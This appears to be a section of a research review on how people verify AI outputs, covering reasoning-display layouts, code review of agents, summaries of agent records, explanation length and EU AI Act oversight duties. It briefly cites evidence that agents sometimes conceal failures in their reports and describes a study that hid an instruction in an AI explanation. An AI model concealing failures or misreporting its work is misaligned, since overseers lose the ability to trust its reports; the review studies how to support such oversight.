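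*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with more encouraging results. In it, 125 university students checked step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts and had to judge whether each was correct and, if not, name the faulty step.

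One layout was plain text. The other three were an interactive version of the text, code-like lines, and a graph whose arrows linked each quantity to the next. All three showed the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's key figures, gave each variable its own colour, and let students move through the steps with buttons.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
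|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students did better with each interactive layout than with plain text on both verdicts and faulty steps. These differences were statistically significant, but there were no significant differences among the three interactive layouts. Students were a few seconds faster with the interactive layouts than with plain text, but no pair of layouts differed significantly in time. The paper reports identical overall test results for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures and is probably a copying error. The comparisons between pairs of layouts are separate tests.

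Nine of the ten solutions each student judged were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. The verdicts alone can't show whether a layout improved sensitivity or just made students more likely to reject. Naming the faulty step is a better test, because a student can't do it by rejecting everything. The gap between plain text and the graph was also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points.

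#### What the result says about load

This experiment supports cognitive load theory's claim that layout matters. The reasoning was the same in every condition, so its difficulty can't explain the differences. Putting the problem beside the solution reduces split attention, and matching colours save the student from searching for a figure. Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit the same way, citing Sweller's 1988 article.

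Students did better with the interactive layouts even though these added a list of numbers already in the problem, so the result doesn't support the idea that fewer words are better. The repetition probably helped because it let students compare each step with the original numbers without going back to find them.

The experiment also can't show which change helped, or whether it helped by reducing load. The researchers treated response time as a sign of effort but didn't measure load directly. Moving through a solution step by step may help people because it makes them judge each step, much as readers of stories caught more errors when they had to mark every sentence. But students did about as well with the code-like layout, which didn't reveal its steps one at a time. Students also found the interactive layouts more engaging, so they may have tried harder.

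These solutions were much easier to check than an agent's record. They had only four to seven steps, and the students could have solved the problems themselves. Most planted errors, such as a wrong calculation or mixed-up units, were in a particular step. The problems also supplied every fact the students needed, whereas an agent's record can lack a needed fact because the agent never opened the web page containing it.

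Software designers are trying similar ideas on longer records. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. In one example, a user saw three errors marked in red in one branch, including a command whose argument list was too long. The user worked out that the agent had finished its technical investigation but failed to turn the results into a web page. Such errors are easy to highlight because the computer reports an error when a command fails, but it reports nothing when an agent guesses a fact such as the price of a child's ticket.

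Tests of these tools don't always measure whether people catch wrong outputs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a study in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent records. The questions covered things like what files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Good answers show that someone can find information in the record, but that is only part of deciding whether to accept the agent's work.

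### Developers who review agents' code

Many professional developers already review the work of software agents. Most of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. Some relied on the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done when they reviewed finished code, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

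These developers can't have been overloaded by text they didn't read. But people may skip a record because they expect it to overload them, and the interviews don't show how often this happens. The developers complained about how much code the agents produced and found that code harder to understand than their own. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

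They dealt with this by giving the agent smaller tasks. A function with a known input and output can be tested separately, which makes mistakes easier to find. In cognitive load theory, smaller tasks reduce the intrinsic load of each check, whereas a better summary reduces only extraneous load. The smaller tasks also help explain why they could manage without reading the records, so these interviews are weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

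Some developers avoided shortcuts. One read and approved every line because colleagues needed to know exactly how the code worked to make decisions. Others asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, to check whether the main parts were connected correctly. But an agent that has misunderstood its own code could draw a misleading diagram, and the reviewer would have to compare it with the code to find out.

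*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study of four software engineers who became less mentally engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in their AI assistant's output. Tiredness and growing trust in the assistant could each explain this.

Reviewers may also benefit from being told what to look for. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code, often with a written description. Developers valued descriptions that gave the purpose of a change and explained the code, because these preserved the reasons for later readers. But the best predictor of both reviewers' engagement and acceptance of the change was whether the developer proposing it had said what kind of feedback they wanted. This is a correlation, and acceptance doesn't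 mean that the code was right.

### Working memory and the size of a code change

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review*, an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, measured how strongly working memory capacity was linked to finding defects. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.24 for defects spread over several places in the code and −0.01 for all others.

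The experiment also included the same type of defect, two values passed to a function in the wrong order, in a small code change and a large one. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the 31-line change, but only 32% to 40% of the time in the 490-line change. This result applies better to agent records than to padding, because the extra lines, like an agent's extra steps, were work that someone had to check.

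Either overload or reduced effort could explain the drop. Baum and colleagues reasoned that if overload was responsible, the drop should have been larger for people with less working memory capacity. They found no reliable sign of this and concluded that they couldn't tell the two explanations apart. Time spent reviewing was the strongest predictor of how many defects people found, which suggests that effort mattered.

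The researchers also varied the order of the code, putting related parts close together for some reviews and scattering them for others. Of the 50 participants, 25 rated the scattered version as more complicated and 13 rated it as less complicated. When the parts of each file stayed together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with related parts close together and 5.5 with them scattered, but this comparison involved only 18 people and was not statistically significant. When the researchers also allowed parts of different files to mix, the average was slightly higher for the scattered order.

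This is close to the test of moving a remark between the invoice's 38 hours and its 35-hour cap, and it was inconclusive. Rahman and Codabux's *Breaking the Alphabet* reports reviewers' concerns that the default file order may cause them to miss bugs, and 66% of the reviewers in the study wanted to be able to change that order.

### What a summary leaves out

A company that uses agents has to decide whether reviewers should start from the full record or a summary. A summary is short enough to read, but its writer may have left out an error that appears in the full record. Reviewers who start from the full record may never get to that error.

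Suppose an agent took 200 steps and made a mistake in one of them. A reviewer with the full record has this chance of catching it:

share of steps read × chance of recognising the mistake.

For a reviewer who reads the whole summary, the chance is

chance that the summary includes the mistake × chance of recognising it there.

If the mistake is equally recognisable in the summary and the full record, the summary is better whenever it is more likely to include the mistake than the reviewer is to read the faulty step. A reviewer who reads 30 of the 200 steps at random has a 15% chance of seeing the mistake. A summary that includes it 20% of the time is better for this reviewer, but would be much worse than the full record for one who reads every step carefully.

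However, the mistake is usually harder to recognise in a summary. "Estimated the youth price because the website did not show it" gives a reviewer an obvious reason to doubt the answer. A summary might shorten this to "Calculated the cost of four visits", which covers the same step but gives no sign that anything is wrong. The summary of DeepSeek R1's reasoning had the same defect because it replaced several steps with a remark about "the necessary calculations".

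A summary written by the agent itself may also omit mistakes, because the agent has no special reason to include a step it hasn't noticed is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. A separate model could write the summary instead, but it would still have to identify which of the 200 steps mattered.

The list of figures in Zhou's experiment avoided this problem because it summarised the question, not the solution. Students still had every step of the solution and could check the steps against the list. The specification's list of requirements has a similar purpose. It is based on what the user asked for, so it can show that the agent never found a youth price. A list of the agent's actions can easily omit this, because failing to find something may not look like an action worth reporting. One participant who used all three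 kinds of summary preferred the specification for this reason.

Even a good specification covers only the omissions its author thinks of. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, but a working product would need software to write them. In their last study, every participant thought the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One pointed out that they could check particular facts, but not whether the search was complete. A reviewer has to visit the website to find a recipe the agent never saw.

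## How much explanation to attach to an output

A company can decide passage by passage what to show its reviewers. For each passage, it needs to know which errors the passage would help reviewers catch and how much time and effort it would take to read.

### A price for each passage

A passage is worth including if

chance that the output is wrong × rise in the chance of catching the error × cost of a missed error > cost of the reviewer's time.

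The numbers that follow are assumptions. One output in ten is wrong, a missed error costs $400, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute. A link to the relevant clause takes 10 seconds to use, which costs $0.17. If it raises the share of errors that reviewers catch by 5 percentage points, say from 60% to 65%, it saves

0.10 × 0.05 × $400 = $2

per output, so the company should include it. A restatement of the request takes 40 seconds to read and costs $0.67. If it doesn't help reviewers catch any errors, the company should leave it out.

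The link would still pay for itself if it raised detection by only half a point. But if the system improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the link saves $0.20 per output, barely more than it costs. A reliable system may therefore warrant a shorter explanation than an unreliable one.

A passage's value also depends on what else is on the screen. A second link to the same clause adds almost nothing. But a reviewer needs both the 38 hours and the 35-hour cap to spot the overpayment, so a designer who judged those two sentences separately might cut both.

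### Two minutes per output

When reviewers have a fixed time for each output, reading an explanation leaves less time for checking, a loss that wages alone don't measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, if a reviewer has two minutes per output, a 50-word explanation takes about 13 seconds to read and leaves 107 seconds for checking, while a 400-word explanation takes about 101 seconds and leaves 19.

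A long explanation can therefore lower accuracy without overloading the reviewer, who might follow all 400 words easily and still have no time to open the contract. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and a reviewer at the slow end of that range would need 137 seconds to read the explanation, which is more time than they have.

When review time is limited, the main cost of a passage is the errors the reviewer misses because of the time spent reading it. If a restatement takes 40 seconds to read, and spending that time on the contract would raise detection by 10 percentage points, the restatement costs 0.10 × 0.10 × $400 = $4 per output in missed errors, six times its cost in wages.

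This assumes that reviewers read everything, and many don't. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the reasons for it as text, a bar chart or highlighting in the student's data.

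People took about four times as long to make their final choice when the AI's suggestion came with an explanation as when they saw the suggestion alone. But in 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who were shown it missed it. But that case was the easiest, and the AI had agreed with everyone who was shown the instruction, so they had little reason to read on.

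A long explanation takes the most time from conscientious reviewers. It gets the least attention when a reviewer already agrees with the AI, which is a problem if both have made the same mistake.

### Explanations that make people check more

An explanation can also change how much checking a reviewer decides to do. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt in *Management Science*, models this mathematically. The decision-maker in the model has limited attention and chooses how much of it to use. The machine is either good, with predictions that are always right, or poor, with predictions that carry no information. The explanation gives the decision-maker a clue about which it is.

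Suppose a reviewer starts with a belief μ that the company owes the full invoice, and the machine then predicts that it does. If θ is the reviewer's belief, after reading the explanation, that the machine is good, then

chance that the company owes the full amount = μ(1 − θ) + θ.

If μ is 60%, an explanation that leaves θ at 90% raises this chance to 96%, and the reviewer may see little point in opening the contract. An explanation that leaves θ at 20% raises it only to 68%, so the reviewer has good reason to check.

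In the model, a low level of explainability doesn't change accuracy or reliance, but it saves people effort. A higher level improves accuracy because people accept fewer wrong predictions, though they also reject more right ones. It can also increase effort, time and fatigue, particularly when people are short of time, have a complex task and doubt the machine.

Effort and accuracy can rise together, so an explanation hasn't necessarily failed if reviewers work harder. The model's results aren't based on human data. Its levels measure how much an explanation reveals about the machine's quality, so a 400-word argument has a low level if it would sound just as good for a wrong answer.

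The pricing rule should also include the predicted increase in needless rejections. If rejecting a correct output costs $20, and the link makes reviewers reject an additional 5% of correct outputs, the extra rejections cost 0.90 × 0.05 × $20 = $0.90 per output. This reduces the link's value after all costs from $1.83 to $0.93.

### A fixed word limit

The simplest policy is to cap every explanation at, say, 100 words, which take about 25 seconds to read. A cap requires no knowledge of the reviewer or the error, and it leaves reviewers time to check the output.

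Layout can save time as well. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. Unstructured explanations added 2.4 times as much time to choosing a recommendation as structured ones did. People accepted more recommendations when structured explanations were always visible than when there were none, but this is only an improvement if the recommendations are right.

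A word limit doesn't control what an explanation includes, so a system can meet it by cutting evidence and keeping advocacy. It also allows the same length for explaining a wrong account number as for explaining a fault that runs through six clauses.

#### Limiting load instead of words

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) describes a method meant to limit cognitive load directly. The method, also called COGAM, simplifies charts that explain statistical models, such as one that predicts house prices. In the main experiment, the most accurate charts gave every feature of a house its own curve, while the simplest showed only a few features, each with a single multiplier drawn as a bar. COGAM produces charts that mix the two forms by smoothing some curves, turning others into bars, and dropping the least informative features.

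The researchers counted load in "visual chunks", the stretches of a curve between its turning points, so a curve with one turning point has two chunks. They then weighted the other elements by timing 305 people as they studied different charts. A bar counted as 0.686 of a chunk and a straight line in its own graph as 1.83 chunks.

Three curves with one turning point each and four bars therefore have a load of 6 + 4 × 0.686 = 8.7. Replacing one curve with a bar reduces the load to 4 + 5 × 0.686 = 7.4. The software tests many combinations of curves and bars and calculates how accurately each predicts prices, so the designer can choose the most accurate chart within a load limit.

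In the main experiment, three groups of 120 to 131 people studied the full set of curves, the bars, or a COGAM mixture. The mixture group read their chart as quickly as the bars group and remembered it as well, while the full set took longer to read and was harder to remember. But when people could look at the chart while working out how a change in one feature would affect the price, the full-set group was the most accurate and the bars group the least.

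This last result is more relevant than the memory test because a reviewer also has the explanation on screen. That result counts against choosing the explanation with the lowest load. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether a prediction was wrong, and only about a fifth of those who tried to take part passed the chart-reading test.

Abdul and colleagues suggest extending the method to text by counting sentences or units of meaning, but a count may not match what readers experience. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, scored the information load of six kinds of support for planning diabetic meals. Text scored lower than a visual explanation (1.52 against 1.75), but only people given text rated the system as significantly more complex afterwards. With 18 people per group, this contrast could be due to chance, but it gives designers no reason to trust such a score without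 testing it.

### Detail on request

Another policy is to show the answer with a line or two of evidence and put the rest behind a button. Reviewers who don't need the detail lose almost no time, and those who have doubts can get it. But the reviewers who would benefit from the detail may not open it.

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. An AI rated the borrowers' risk of default. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them.

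Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially explanations that might involve race or gender. This difference faded when the explanations were purely financial or omitted demographic details. But when participants saw an explanation and learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, they were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation.

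A second experiment found a different reason people leave detail unopened. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that a rating based on the gap would be misleading. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter guided them through this reasoning.

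A reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't may therefore fail to see that the explanation has become worth reading. Someone who already agrees with the AI may not open it either, judging by how quickly Spillner's participants moved on. A company that pays reviewers by the number of invoices they approve also gives them a reason to skip the explanation.

Because of these habits, useful evidence loses much of its value when it is hidden. With the original assumptions, the link is worth $2 − $0.17 = $1.83 per output if everyone uses it. If it is behind a button and only 45% of reviewers find it, it is worth $0.82, assuming those reviewers are no more likely than the rest to benefit from it. Hiding makes more sense for text that helps only some reviewers, such as the general rule about hourly invoices. A fact that could overturn the verdict should be visible from the start.

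### Text fitted to the reviewer

A company could also adjust the explanation to each reviewer's expertise, because commentary that helps a newcomer can hinder an expert (the expertise reversal effect).

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes more broadly that systems use language models to write explanations suited to each person's background. Many systems justify a recommended change of dose with scores such as "age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08", but a nurse needs to know why the change makes clinical sense. The researchers made their proposal after studying six nursing staff in German home care and interviewing six AI experts.

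Meske and colleagues describe explanations meant to answer "Why does this make sense?", but they did not test whether such explanations help people catch wrong recommendations. The explanations may not help, because a language model can answer that question fluently even for a wrong dose. Meske and colleagues also ask how designers can keep the explanations faithful.

The reader's knowledge of the subject may also be the wrong basis for deciding how much to explain. In Spillner's experiment, how well people thought they knew the subject had no clear effect on whether they changed their minds, but their experience with AI did. The table shows how often people who saw the text switched to the AI's answer after it disagreed with them.

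| Reader of the text explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience followed the AI almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A company that gave newcomers longer explanations, as the research on teaching recommends, could make them easier to mislead. The finding comes from an exploratory comparison that relied on people's own reports of their experience.

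Readers also differ in motivation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that measures to make people think before relying on an AI mostly benefited those who enjoy demanding thought. Employers can't easily infer that trait from a job title, but they know who joined recently, so the safest adjustment is to add background for newcomers while showing everyone the same evidence.

### No explanation

The simplest policy is to show only the output. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it gives the recommendation alone.

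Explanations can also distract people from what they are supposed to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking while people considered an AI's advice on a shift plan. When the advice came with explanations, people looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They liked the explanations, but having them didn't change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were.

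By contrast, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, conclude that people perform tasks better with AI that explains its predictions. They start from the problem that people can't easily compare a prediction with their own knowledge if they don't know how the AI made it. Explanations also greatly improved people's answers to the LSAT problems, where people could check every step.

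Leaving out the explanation also doesn't stop people from deferring to an AI. In the diabetes experiment, participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right.

Leaving out arguments for accepting the output is easier to justify than leaving out evidence. The best default is therefore to show the evidence that could overturn the output, with links to its sources, and put background behind a button. In hard cases where a mistake would be serious, arguments for both sides, like those in the experiment with exam problems, may be worth the extra length.

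### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to consider how much explanation to attach to an output, but it doesn't set a length. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, which use them.

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. This phrase applies to the instructions for the whole system, not the text beside each output, so a company can't cite it as a legal word limit on explanations.

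Under the human-oversight duty in Article 14 of the Commission's text, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to interpret and override its outputs, understand its limits, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its outputs too much.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it when a reviewer has 19 seconds to check an invoice. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, rather than the provider, usually decides how many outputs each reviewer must handle.

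These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Checking a supplier's invoice would probably not count as high-risk, but assessing a person's loan application would.

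### A test with planted errors

An organisation can replace the assumed numbers with its own by planting known errors among the outputs its reviewers check. Zhou and colleagues used a similar method in their experiment, taking mathematics solutions from a set with nine types of planted error, including wrong calculations, missing steps, invented facts and steps that contradict each other. They drew 50 examples of each type, along with 50 correct solutions.

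For invoices, the organisation would start with outputs that specialists have confirmed are right, then alter some to contain mistakes the system has made before. The explanation should support the wrong answer, as it usually would in practice. The planted errors should also include omissions, such as a missing cap. They should not resemble Spillner's hidden instruction, which people could miss while still making good decisions. Reviewers should know that the test is running, but not which outputs belong to it, and the software must stop any planted error from leading to a payment.

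The software then randomly assigns each output a short explanation, a long one or none. As in the larger experiment proposed earlier, the short and long versions contain the same evidence, and the organisation records the reviewer's verdict, the time taken and whether the reviewer opened the contract. The organisation should keep planted errors rare.

The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject) need to be reported separately. The table uses invented results for 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the same assumed costs as before.

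| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 35% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 8% | 5% |
| Time per output | 100 s | 130 s |
| Accuracy | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Cost of missed errors | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of needless rejections | $1,440 | $900 |
| Cost of reviewers' time | $1,667 | $2,167 |
| Total cost | $17,107 | $19,067 |

Reviewers are more accurate with the long explanation, but they miss five more errors, so it costs $1,960 more. Accuracy alone would be misleading here, as in the earlier example of persuasion.

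A survey of reviewers could also mislead the organisation, because participants in *To Trust or to Think* preferred and trusted the systems that seemed less demanding, even though they performed poorly with those systems.

The main obstacle is the number of planted errors needed. The organisation needs about 1,470 verdicts on planted errors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 40%. Twenty reviewers who each see two planted errors a day would take about 15 weeks to compare two versions, and longer once the analysis allows for differences between reviewers. A smaller company could test only large changes, such as removing the explanation altogether. It would also have to repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.
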